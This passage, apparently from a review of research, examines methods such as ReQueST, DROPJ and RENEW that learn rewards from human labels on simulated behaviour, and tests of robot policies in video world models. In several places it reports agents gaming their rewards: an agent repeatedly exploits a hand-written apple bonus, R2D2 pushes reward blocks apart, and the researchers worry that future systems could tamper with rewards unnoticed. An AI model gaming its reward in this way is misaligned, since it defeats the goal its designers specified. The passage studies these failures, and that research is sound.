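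Staying out of the trap didn't guarantee success for ReQueST either. In the results that Leike and Reddy (2019) published on DeepMind's website in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, its success rate fluctuated between about 60% and 80%.

The researchers designed this test so that real runs would rarely reach the trap. The agent moves at most 0.01 per step and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an agent acting at random typically ends up no more than about 0.3 from its starting corner. An agent that follows the reward model finds the goal nearby and has no reason to go further. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation reward models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. Its advantage on these two tasks depended entirely on the change between training and test. Such changes are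 common outside the laboratory, but the gap between 100% and zero results from where the designers put the trap, so it is a poor guide to how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

The navigation test also made little use of a simulator. The researchers wrote the rules of movement by hand, set λ to zero, and limited each question to a single move from the starting corner to any point on the square, so the program was in effect labelling one point at a time. One such move could land in the trap, which the agent itself would have needed many steps to reach. The experiment shows that labels on imagined states can teach a reward model where a trap is, but not whether a learned simulator would depict a trap missing from its recordings.

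The test also does not settle whether the whole process would be safe, because Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the random exploration used to record data for a simulator can itself enter unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations by experts, or records of past failures. Safe demonstrations would avoid the danger but would leave the simulator without data about what happens when something goes wrong.

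Car Racing, a video game that shows the track from above, comes closer to the intended use. The simulator learned from random driving to predict 64-by-64-pixel images, and each question was an imagined clip of 50 steps. Driving onto a new piece of road counted as good, and leaving the road counted as unsafe. Training and test started in the same way, so ReQueST did not have the built-in advantage it had in the other tasks. According to Leike and Reddy, its agent reached a reward of almost 1,700, while both baselines stayed below 1,000. The baselines had collected repetitive clips that rarely showed the car off the road.

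Part of this gain came from having a simulator and part from choosing what to simulate. When Reddy and colleagues drew random clips from the same simulator, performance in Car Racing was much worse, but the other two tasks only took longer to learn. They also tried removing each acquisition function in turn. In Car Racing, performance fell most without the low-reward clips, which showed the car heading straight for the grass. In the other two tasks, the uncertainty function mattered most. For the digits, seeking novelty helped at first but later hindered learning, because images with different codes often looked alike.

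In the navigation task, the first high-reward questions were beyond the goal, in the upper right corner, which showed that the reward model was extrapolating wrongly. The program labelled that corner neutral, and later high-reward questions were in the goal. Low-reward questions were concentrated in the trap, and uncertain ones along the edges of the goal and the trap. Besides helping with training, the questions can help a person decide whether to deploy the agent, since someone who keeps seeing bad behaviour in the clips built for high reward has good reason not to deploy it yet.

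### Realistic questions and informative questions

The constant λ controls how far ReQueST may depart from likely behaviour to find a useful label. Suppose clip A scores 3 on the acquisition function and has a log-likelihood of −2, while clip B scores 5 and has a log-likelihood of −10. With λ at zero, ReQueST selects B for labelling. With λ at 0.5, adding λ times the log-likelihood to each score gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 0, so ReQueST selects A. The choice switches at λ = 0.25. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the setting in which the simulator computes every next state and the search can change only the actions and, in some cases, the starting state.

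The best setting differed by task. An intermediate value worked best for the digits, and infinity worked best in Car Racing. In navigation, the researchers tested only zero and infinity. Zero worked and infinity failed, as they had intended when they designed the task.

Reddy and colleagues explain this by how the states the agent faces change between training and test. The questions have to go beyond the recordings if the agent will face states that the recordings lack, but unusual questions waste labels if the states will be similar. They add that a person may not be able to interpret an unrealistic clip of a car.

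The kind of unrealism probably matters too. In navigation, an impossible jump still ends at a real position, which the program can label correctly. In Car Racing, a search that is free to alter the images can produce ones that match no position on any track, so no label is correct. The researchers found such clips incomprehensible even when λ was high. To get usable clips, they had to start each one from a real recorded image and limit how far the search could change the simulator's predictions.

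These settings may not suit human labellers. A program that reads the agent's coordinates can label a strange-looking clip as easily as a normal one, so the experiments leave out one of the main drawbacks of a low λ, and people might need a higher one. But a high λ can still favour unrealistic trajectories, because p(τ) measures how likely a trajectory is according to the generative model, which can be wrong. If the warehouse simulator extends the floor past position 8, a robot rolling across that floor counts as realistic.

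*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that uses no simulator and gives up realism almost completely. EARS describes a trajectory only by the totals of a few features, such as the number of critically ill people and the strictness of a lockdown. It draws each total at random from a range estimated by a language model, so many of the combinations could never occur. The labeller compares two such descriptions, which differ in at most two features to make the choice easier.

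The researchers tested EARS on tasks involving pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with a program as the labeller. EARS generally needed no more comparisons than methods that learned from real trajectories. The researchers measured only how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories. They did not train a policy on that reward, so they could not have detected reward exploitation. They had also fitted the labelling program to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories.

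In a second test, a language model labelled the pairs after reading a description of the goal. For one version of the insulin task, the correlation between the learned and true rankings was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. In one version of the traffic task, EARS did worse than having the language model write the reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about trajectories that could not happen.

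### Comparing simulated trajectories while the agent learns

ReQueST needs a label for every step of every clip, but *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) introduces MoP-RL, which needs only a judgement of which of two simulated trajectories is better. MoP-RL obtains these trajectories as a by-product of planning. Before each action, the agent samples many action sequences, simulates them, keeps the few that the current reward model scores highest, samples new sequences close to those, and repeats this several times. MoP-RL saves some trajectories from every round, so the saved set ranges from poor behaviour in the early rounds to behaviour that the current reward model scores highly in the late ones. It then requests labels for the pairs whose comparison should be most informative about the reward.

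The labeller was again a program, which never made mistakes and skipped pairs that were almost equally good. In a simple maze, with 60 questions for each method, MoP-RL succeeded every time after 30 training runs, whereas PEBBLE, a method without a simulator, needed 200. But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to train its simulator, and PEBBLE had used only 150 to warm up. The totals are therefore 1,030 and 350, so MoP-RL needed about three times as much real interaction. Liu and colleagues point out that the same simulator can serve several users with different preferences. If PEBBLE can reuse its warm-up too, and every user needs as many training runs as the first, the two methods need the same total number of runs for five users.

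In an image-based version of the maze, PEBBLE never succeeded. MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of runs, and in 69% when the researchers first trained the reward model using ten demonstrations. To do this, they simulated noisy copies of the demonstrated behaviour and automatically ranked the noisier ones lower, which required no real runs or extra labels.

Human labellers would see only simulated behaviour in MoP-RL, but the method still carries physical risk because the agent acts in the real environment while it learns, and a bonus for unfamiliar states encourages it to explore. Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks to future work. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a later method, DROPJ, which collects comparisons of imagined segments offline, together with the labeller's reasons.

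### Asking which trajectory is more realistic

All these methods use the answers to train a reward model and do not change the simulator's predictions. RENEW, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, uses the answers to correct the simulator instead.

The wording of the question matters in their maze example, where the run through the wall takes 3 steps and the run around it takes 7. If each step scores −1, the runs total −3 and −7, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person asked which run is better will choose the one through the wall. That answer correctly reflects the person's preference for a quick exit, but it doesn't indicate whether the wall is solid, and a policy trained in this simulator will learn to walk through it. If the same person were asked which run is more realistic, they would choose the longer one. The question about realism would also let a clinician object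 to an implausible simulated recovery without teaching a reward model that recovery is bad.

RENEW keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces the total reward of a segment with its log-likelihood under the simulator, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the simulator gives to each next state. For a single step, this reduces to

P(A judged more realistic than B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

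If the simulator gives a 60% probability to passing through the wall and 20% to stopping in front of it, the formula predicts a 25% chance that the labeller will find stopping more realistic. When the labeller does choose stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

Learning a simulator from such answers alone takes a great many of them. In several small puzzle games, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to train a simulator with accuracy at least comparable to one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. A recorded transition contains the whole next state, whereas a comparison only indicates which of two candidates is closer to it. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about 1,400 hours to make a million comparisons.

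Repairing an existing simulator takes much less labelling. The researchers trained maze simulators, each made of three networks, on 500 recorded transitions per network. RENEW then chose its questions mostly from states where the networks disagreed, and recalculated the disagreement after each of three rounds of training. With 1,600 labels, or a little over two hours of work at the same pace, accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. Questions from randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on choosing the questions well. In 20-by-20 mazes, the difference was smaller, with 94.9% for RENEW and 93.2% for random choice, and the margins of error overlapped.

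Choosing questions by disagreement had another benefit in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After 100,000 labels from randomly chosen states, the simulator's error had risen from 0.038 to 0.043, whereas with RENEW it fell to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that asking about states the simulator already predicts well can overwrite correct predictions.

An accuracy of 97.2% still leaves many errors in a long run. If the errors were independent and evenly spread, a simulated run of 30 steps would be free of errors about 2% of the time before the repair and 43% after it. A policy in training would encounter errors more often, because training steers it towards those that raise its reward. The researchers measured the simulator's accuracy and how much its networks disagreed, but did not check whether a policy trained in the repaired simulator still walked through walls. RENEW can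 also miss a wall that all three networks predict the agent can pass through. The networks disagree little there, so RENEW seldom selects that wall for a query, and when it does, both candidates are likely to show the agent passing through.

The results were also weaker for continuous movement. On two standard control tasks, driving a car up a hill and swinging a jointed arm, randomly chosen questions worked better than RENEW when each question offered two candidates for the next state. The simulator's candidates were usually close together, so the answers carried little information, and disagreement between the networks was a less reliable guide to where the errors were.

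The program that answered these questions compared each candidate with the true next state and chose the closer one. A person would not know the true next state and would have to rely on a general sense of how objects behave. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect this to be enough for obvious violations such as passing through a wall, and they cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations in which people judged such violations reliably. They do not expect it to work for finer physics. It is much harder for a person to tell which of two braking distances is correct than to reject a robot that rolls across empty air.

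## Experiments in which people judge imagined behaviour

Early studies of this kind used hand-built driving simulators. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how a person would like a car to drive. People often cannot demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give one a numerical score, so the researchers showed them two simulated drives and asked which they preferred.

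The reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as the distance to other cars, and the learner had to find the weights. Every combination of weights starts as a candidate, and when a person prefers drive A to drive B, the combinations that score B higher become less plausible. Sadigh and colleagues chose each comparison to rule out as much of the space of candidates as possible. If a comparison splits the candidates in half, either answer rules out half of them, and 20 such comparisons leave about a millionth. People sometimes answer wrongly, so the method treats contradicted candidates as less likely instead of deleting them.

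For each question, a program constructed both drives from scratch, within the simulated car's limits. In tests, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not construct the drives. The researchers then tried the method with people.

A follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), had ten people answer 150 driving questions each. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, although the system only had to steer at a fixed speed. The learned weights were very similar across the ten people, but two people's weights for avoiding collisions differed slightly. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a later account of the same study, suggests this may reflect a more aggressive style.

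Designers had already built much of the information about safety into these systems. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), the researchers prepared 7,000 questions from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. Every drive shown was optimal for some reward function, and the researchers had discarded functions that rewarded crashing. This reduced the number of labels needed, but they did not test whether people's answers could teach the car not to crash.

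Small errors in a learned reward can also matter. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, studied an autonomous car that predicts another driver's behaviour from a learned reward. At an intersection, the two cars could collide once the driver's true reward differed from the learned one by 0.025. In a lane change, they could collide once the difference reached 0.11. Sadigh set the likely error after a person had answered 100 comparisons at 0.1, which was small enough for the lane change but four times too large for the intersection. Sadigh also cautions that people may not drive the way they prefer in comparisons.

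A learner's scoring method can favour questions that a person cannot usefully answer. Suppose the learner uses the Bradley-Terry formula and shows two identical drives. Every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so any answer halves the weight of every candidate. A measure that counts only the weight removed gives this question a high score, although the candidates' relative weights stay the same and the answer provides no information. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) therefore weighs the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to answer with confidence. *CRED* (2025) varies the setting as well as the behaviour, asking people about routes in imagined environments so that the learned reward carries over to new places. It still assumes that the relevant features are already known.

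### Sketching rewards in a 3D world

The driving simulators had hand-written rules of motion, so people did not have to interpret the blurred or impossible scenes that a learned simulator can produce. Rahtz and colleagues gave people this harder task when they tested ReQueST, which had previously got its labels from a program. People recorded the data for the learned simulator and judged the clips it generated.

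The agent sees a small arena from a first-person view and has 900 steps, or about 15 seconds, to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determines the reward that a standard learner receives, and touching a block counts as unsafe because it lets the agent tamper with its own reward. Both versions were simulated, but the researchers counted accidents as if they were real.

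Twenty contractors each spent eight hours steering the agent, and together they recorded about 15,000 runs. The researchers instructed them to explore as thoroughly as possible, including the edges, without falling or touching a block. They then trained the learned simulator on these recordings.

A contractor labelled the simulator's clips by drawing reward sketches. A reward sketch is a curve under the video whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. The instructions were to draw the curve at 0 when no apple was in view, raise it towards 10 as the agent came very close to one, and drop it to −10 as soon as the agent got too close to an edge or a block. The contractor was therefore mainly estimating distances by eye, using a reward that the researchers had already described in words.

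One contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips of random behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these clips, then searched for action sequences with especially high or low predicted reward. One contractor sketched 200 of the resulting clips in two hours. At most two people therefore provided the labels, although twenty had helped record the data.

In the cliff version, the finished agent ate 2 of the 3 apples on average. An agent acting at random ate 1 and fell in about half of its runs. R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning program that received the true reward, learned to eat all 3, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by mistakes contractors made while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, and they expect that more careful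 contractors could bring the number of falls close to zero.

R2D2 is a weak baseline for safety because its only protection against accidents is a penalty of −1 for each fall. Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of −5 and −10, but R2D2 then failed to learn the task. The comparison shows how much safer ReQueST is than unprotected trial and error, but not whether it does better than other safety methods. They say that a learned safety constraint would have been an especially useful comparison.

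In the version with blocks, R2D2 pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high whether or not it ate any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its reward came from the sketches. ReQueST still touched blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

### Why sketches worked better than sparse labels

Rahtz and colleagues also tried the three labels of the original ReQueST: "good" when the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" near an edge or block, and "neutral" otherwise. That agent barely managed to eat one apple. The reward model had few examples of success to learn from, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating. A sketch is informative whenever an apple is in view, because the curve rises as the agent approaches.

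The researchers suspect that sparse labels also made it harder to construct useful clips. The predicted reward may stay flat until the agent reaches an apple, which would leave ReQueST's search with no direction to follow. They couldn't test this because the reward models trained on sparse labels were too poor.

Sketches also had a drawback, because the best way to score highly on a reward based on distance is to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers therefore added a rule by hand, although the system was meant to reduce the need for such rules. The rule gave a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally meant that the agent had eaten an apple. The agent sometimes exploited this rule by approaching an apple, turning sharply away, and repeating this to collect more bonuses.

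More labels would probably not have helped much, since the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. Most of the problems seem to have come from the simulator, in which apples appeared and disappeared and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Planning was also slow, as model predictive control took about 15 minutes on 50 machines to plan a 15-second run.

The reported number of accidents also leaves out the trials used to tune the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped that developers could check an agent in the learned simulator before deployment, but their simulators were not accurate enough. The reward model's error on held-out sketches also predicted the agent's performance poorly. So they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real application. On a physical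 robot, any falls during these trials would add to the contractors' mistakes.

The method also depends on people being able to explore safely. Twenty contractors can learn to walk around an arena, but only a few experts can fly a helicopter, and exploration alone would not record the unusual movements of aerobatics. The method also needs states that are close to danger but not yet disastrous. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor may have no such state, because the accident happens as soon as the gripper opens. People must also be able to recognise danger. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for current tasks but worry that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise.

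### Playing inside the simulator

ReQueST's search for useful clips takes computing time and may keep a labeller waiting. In DROPJ, which Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues present in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a person instead makes the clips by playing inside the learned simulator.

The main experiment used the Car Racing game from the ReQueST study, in which leaving the road is unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained a simulator on 600 games they had played themselves. A person used the arrow keys to drive in the simulator, exploring freely and sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. A program drew random pairs of 20-step segments from these drives, and the person judged whether each segment was safe. If both were, the person also said which was better. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers, then deployed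 an agent that used model predictive control.

The safety answers are the "justifications" in the method's name. They determine the target for the predicted probability that the person prefers the left clip:

| Judgement | Target |
|---|---|
| Left safe, right unsafe | 1 |
| Both safe, left better | 0.75 |
| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 |
| Both safe, right better | 0.25 |
| Left unsafe, right safe | 0 |

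An ordinary label has a target probability of 0.75, which the Bradley-Terry formula gives when the left clip's total reward is about 1.1 higher than the right clip's. Training widens the difference to that point and then stops. A safety label has a target of 1, which no finite difference can produce, so training on it keeps widening the difference. If the reward model starts with a prediction of 0.5, the initial gradient on the difference is also twice as large for a safety label, because the prediction is 0.5 away from the target instead of 0.25.

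The paper presents this argument as a theorem that the reward model will prioritise safety. The argument explains why the reward model gives more weight to safety labels, but it doesn't bound how often the car will leave the road, which also depends on the simulator, the planner and the clips the person labelled.

### What play and safety labels each contributed

Playing in the simulator took much less time than constructing clips. On the researchers' computer, ReQueST needed more than three minutes to construct one 50-step clip, so the 75 clips for its best agent took about 242 minutes. A ReQueST agent trained on 45 clips still needed 145 minutes of computing. Playing took only 5 minutes, for ten games of 30 seconds. Answering 500 DROPJ comparisons took another 66 minutes, while the 3,675 labels for ReQueST took about 102. Rahtz and colleagues used only one round of constructed clips, so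 a team could avoid some of the waiting by generating them before the labeller arrives.

The evidence that playing also produces a better agent is weak. To isolate the effect of play, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST with a version in which the person played but gave the same sparse labels. The version with play earned a higher return, which is the total true reward, but the one-sided p-value was 0.06 (a two-sided test would give about 0.12). Time on the grass did not differ. Play produced more varied clips (a diversity score of 25.6, compared with 14.4), though ReQueST reached a few kinds of state that the player missed.

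These rare situations may be the ones that matter for safety, although Kazantzidis and colleagues think the agent probably doesn't need to prioritise them. ReQueST looks for clips that the current reward model rates too highly, while a person who plays before any reward model exists cannot know where it will go wrong. The researchers suggest starting with play, then adding a few rounds of the slower method, constructing clips, only to look for remaining mistakes.

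Replacing sparse labels with comparisons improved the return considerably for the same amount of labelling time but had no clear effect on safety. Adding justifications made the driving safer. After 500 answers, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons, and it slowed down for corners that the others often took too fast. However, its return was lower than that of the best version with plain comparisons. DrQ-v2, a standard learner with access to the true reward, drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps during training and still did not avoid it completely afterwards.

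These differences come from ten test runs of the best agent for each method, and most of these agents were trained on one person's answers. The p-values therefore indicate only whether a difference would probably persist in more runs with the same agents, not with other labellers. The researchers also chose the best agents by testing them in the game itself. As in the cliff experiment, doing this with a physical car would be risky.

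In a harder game with potholes and other cars, the labeller named the most serious problem in each pair, and the researchers gave each kind of problem its own target. Small changes to these targets had large effects. A target of 0.98 caps the difference in reward at about 3.9, while a target of 1 sets no cap. When the target was 1 for grass and 0.98 for potholes and cars, the agent almost never drove on the grass but hit more potholes and cars. Reducing only the target for cars also led to more pothole hits, because collisions pushed the agent's car into potholes.

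The benefit of giving ordinary preferences a lower target also became less clear. With potholes alone, the lower target improved both safety and return. When other cars were added, it reduced collisions but increased the time on grass and the number of potholes hit. A designer who adjusts these targets is therefore choosing between kinds of accident, and may have to run the car to see the effect. The game also needed 1,500 comparisons, or almost four hours of work at the measured pace.

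### How reliably people judge generated clips

Kazantzidis and colleagues gave 600 DROPJ questions to a second person, who understood the instructions as well as the first. Both people skipped 172 of them, for reasons including visual errors and ambiguous behaviour. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of pairs with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of pairs with two safe clips.

The 2% figure applies only to clips that both people felt able to judge. They disagreed on 6 of the 325 safety-critical pairs that at least one of them answered, and one of them skipped another 32, so they failed to give matching answers on about 12%. Skipping unclear clips keeps bad labels out of the reward model, but it leaves gaps in the labels where the simulator looks least convincing.

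The agent trained on the second person's answers never drove on the grass in its tests, but it approached the edge slightly more often, probably because this person treated most borderline cases as safe. Two people following the same protocol can therefore teach slightly different safety margins.

The researchers deliberately corrupted some of the answers to test how many mistakes the method could tolerate. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the DROPJ car lost some return but still almost never drove on the grass. These changes could only move the target between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas a wrong answer about an unsafe clip can move it from 1 to 0. DROPJ was somewhat resistant to errors in up to 10% of the safety-critical answers, but its performance collapsed when more than about 15% were wrong. A careful labeller may stay well below that level, but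 fatigue and blurred video could push the error rate above it.

Rahtz and colleagues found many labels worth correcting. They trained a small reward model on the sketches, looked at those it fitted worst, corrected the errors and repeated this until they found no more problems. Kazantzidis and colleagues tried a similar check, in which the labeller reconsiders an answer if several reward models predict a different one or disagree with each other. In a preliminary test it easily caught obvious slips. Like other checks that rely on several models, it fails when all the models make the same mistake.

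Instructions for unclear clips can also introduce errors. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a reward of 0 when they could not tell what was happening. Zero is a sensible answer for a person, but it gives an unreadable clip a higher reward than a visible danger, which gets −10. If the simulator's images often break down near an edge, the reward model may learn that the area is neutral.

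Two labellers can also agree and be wrong about the world, since the same simulator error can mislead both. To test whether their judgements of an imagined clip are accurate, researchers have to compare them with what happens when a robot carries out the same actions.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested imagined video in simulated robot tasks, though the judge was a trained program rather than a person. The program had to pick the best of five possible action sequences, and the researchers scored its choice by what happened when the robot executed it. The chosen sequence succeeded 30% of the time when the program saw only the starting image, the instruction and the planned actions. Adding imagined video raised this to 33%, while video of the actual execution raised it to 51%. Imagined video thus provided only about 15% of the improvement that video of the execution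 did. People might do better or worse than this program, but they too can judge only the consequences that the video shows.

### Whether the recordings must contain failures

The ReQueST and DROPJ studies differ on whether a learned simulator needs recordings of accidents. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained new simulators and had contractors sketch rewards for the new clips. The agents' safety did not change significantly in either version of the task. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, such as a car rolling gently into a foam barrier.

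Only Rahtz and colleagues tested their answer. The recordings for DROPJ always included some deliberate mistakes, so its experiments don't show whether the simulator could do without examples of failure. With 25 recorded games instead of 600, the car still drove surprisingly well even though the simulator could barely reproduce a corner, which suggests that DROPJ can work with a rather crude simulator. With only 10 games, the car drove poorly.

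The tasks also differ in what counts as unsafe. In the cliff task, the labeller gives the lowest score as soon as the agent gets too close to the edge. Careful contractors can record many views from there without falling, so the simulator never has to show a fall. In Car Racing, driving on the grass is itself unsafe, and the car can continue across it or return to the road. A simulator trained without examples of cars on grass would have to extrapolate what happens next, and the labeller would be judging that extrapolation. For hazards such as cliffs, Kazantzidis and colleagues also recommend treating nearby states as unsafe, so the two studies agree more than their advice suggests.

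In the warehouse, staff could steer the robot carefully to position 8 and record the edge from there. If labellers mark position 8 as too close, the robot learns to stop at 7. It stays safe without anyone recording a fall, but it loses the use of position 8.

This works only if danger is visible in advance. A camera can show a cliff before the robot reaches it, but may not show that a cup is about to slip. Both studies suggest practising with plastic cups in such cases, to record failures at little cost. The simulator would then have to apply what it learned to porcelain, which neither study tested.

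The result from the cliff and block tasks also has limits. For each version, the researchers trained three reward models on the same sketches and tested each in five batches of 100 runs, so they could have missed a small increase in rare accidents. A fall also ended the run, so the agent never had to recover from one. A car that slides onto the grass has to recover, and safe recordings would contain few examples of how to do it.

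Failures are harder to avoid when the aim is to find where the simulator is wrong. Kong and colleagues trained a second program to recognise imagined successes that would go badly in practice. Its training examples came from 32,000 pairs of imagined and executed behaviour, and it could learn the warning signs only from pairs in which the predicted outcome was good and the actual outcome was poor. Adding this check to the method raised the trained robot policy's success rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The robot's failures took place in a hand-built simulator, but collecting the same examples on a physical robot would mean carrying out actions that fail.

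The simulator may also need new examples of failure as the policy changes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which keeps retraining its simulator on the updated policy's behaviour because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. Running the updated policy on a physical robot to collect this data would again be risky.

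## Checks of simulated behaviour against the real world

A label on a simulated clip misleads the reward model if the same actions would have ended differently in reality. Robotics researchers have begun to run the same policies in a learned simulator and on a real robot to check whether the success rates agree. Their goal is to compare policies without running every one on hardware, and they rarely use people's labels on these clips to train a reward model. But their results show how far a judgement of simulated behaviour can be trusted.

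### Running a robot policy inside a video model

The simulator in these studies is an action-conditioned video model, which generates the next frames from the earlier frames and the robot's planned movements. Researchers usually start with a video generator trained on ordinary footage and train it further on robot recordings that include the movement commands. A run in *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) proceeds as follows.

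1. The policy receives real images of a starting scene from the robot's three cameras and plans its next 25 movements, which cover 2.5 seconds.
2. The video model generates 24 frames for each camera, showing what the first 24 movements would do.
3. The program keeps the first 16 frames and discards the rest.
4. The policy plans again from the generated frames, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 seconds.

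In closed-loop evaluation, the policy reacts to what the video model generates, whereas in open-loop evaluation the video model replays movements recorded in a real trial. A new policy has no such recording, so labelling its behaviour without running it in the real world requires closed-loop evaluation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that many models look strong in open-loop tests but perform much worse in closed-loop ones.

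Each clip then needs a score. Tseng and colleagues used trained annotators who did not know which clips were real. They marked whether the robot went for the right object, lifted it and put it in the right place. Other teams use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, sent frames from each clip to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether the robot had completed the task. On videos with known outcomes, GPT-4o recognised 95% of the successes in a hand-built simulator and 81% of those on a real robot, and it rarely mistook a failure for a success. Missing successes makes a policy look worse than it is. If the model misses 19% of them, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed about 65% of the time.

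Yes-or-no scoring also penalises the policy for the video model's mistakes. If the robot picks up the right object and it then vanishes from the video, the judge records a failure. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, therefore had GPT-4o score progress from 0 to 5 and give credit for what the robot achieved before the video went wrong. This improved the ranking of policies, but it would not solve the problem for safety labels, because if a cup vanishes from the gripper, credit for the grasp doesn't indicate whether the cup would have fallen.

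### High correlation with wrong success rates

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the pairs of predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Any rising line will do, so the predictions can be far from the real values. Suppose the warehouse team tests four policies on the real robot and in two simulators:

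| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 85% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| D | 30% | 20% | 65% |

Both simulators have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1. If the team approves every policy with a predicted success rate of at least 80%, simulator 1 leads it to reject all four, and simulator 2 leads it to approve B, which fails in 30% of real runs. The team could correct the predictions after a few real trials, but only if the next policy fits the same linear relationship between predicted and real success rates.

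Two other measures concern only the order of the policies. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the policies' ranks. The mean maximum rank violation averages each policy's worst ordering mistake against another policy. The size of a mistake is the difference between the two policies in the real world. If simulator 1 had given A 40% and B 50%, A and B would each have a violation of 0.2 and C and D would have 0, for an average of 0.1. With the table's actual figures, the average is 0 for both simulators.

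Quevedo and colleagues found that a single video model can predict success rates that are too low in some cases and too high in others. They compared its predictions with results from LIBERO, a hand-built simulator, rather than from a real robot. They first tested a policy that had produced some of the video model's training data. On four groups of tasks, the policy succeeded 91%, 72%, 56% and 47% of the time in LIBERO, while the video model predicted 69%, 56%, 28% and 16%. The predictions were all too low, but they ranked the groups correctly, and their Pearson correlation with the LIBERO rates works out at 0.98. The researchers then added random noise to the policy's movements. At three increasing levels of noise, the policy succeeded 9%, 6% and 0% of the time in LIBERO, while the video model predicted 50%, 28% and 12%. These predictions were also in the right order, but they were much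 too high.

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the video model preserves rankings, which holds within each set of policies but not when the two sets are combined. The original policy's average success rate over the four groups is 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the video model. The policy with the least noise succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the video model, so the video model ranks a policy that nearly always fails above one that usually succeeds. The margins of error on the video model's two predictions overlap, but the difference in LIBERO is 58 points. A person labelling these clips would be most misled about the unfamiliar behaviour, which the labels are supposed to cover.

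The project was later renamed WorldGym and moved on to policies for real robots, starting each simulated run from the first frame of a real run. Yang reports in *WorldGym* that success rates in the video model correlate highly with those in the real world.

### How many policies each figure rests on

Several teams, including Jeon and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues, have compared how fixed policies perform in a video model and on real robots. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to a two-armed robot to make the same comparison (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025).

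| Study | Policies | Tasks | Scored by | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 versions of one policy | 5 | People | "Strong" on familiar scenes |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Many, from a shared benchmark | GPT-4o | 0.989 |
| Tseng and colleagues | 7 versions of one design | 2 | People | 0.929 |

Choromanski and colleagues used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with 8-second clips. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, though the success rates it predicted were too low. The researchers then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built each edited scene in reality. For their best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these four changes was 0.86. With only four points, a correlation at least that high would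 occur about 7% of the time if the two rates were unrelated and normally distributed. Unlike a success rate, the clips also showed that the policy often failed with an unfamiliar object because it reached for a familiar one, such as a banana when the instruction named a pink brush.

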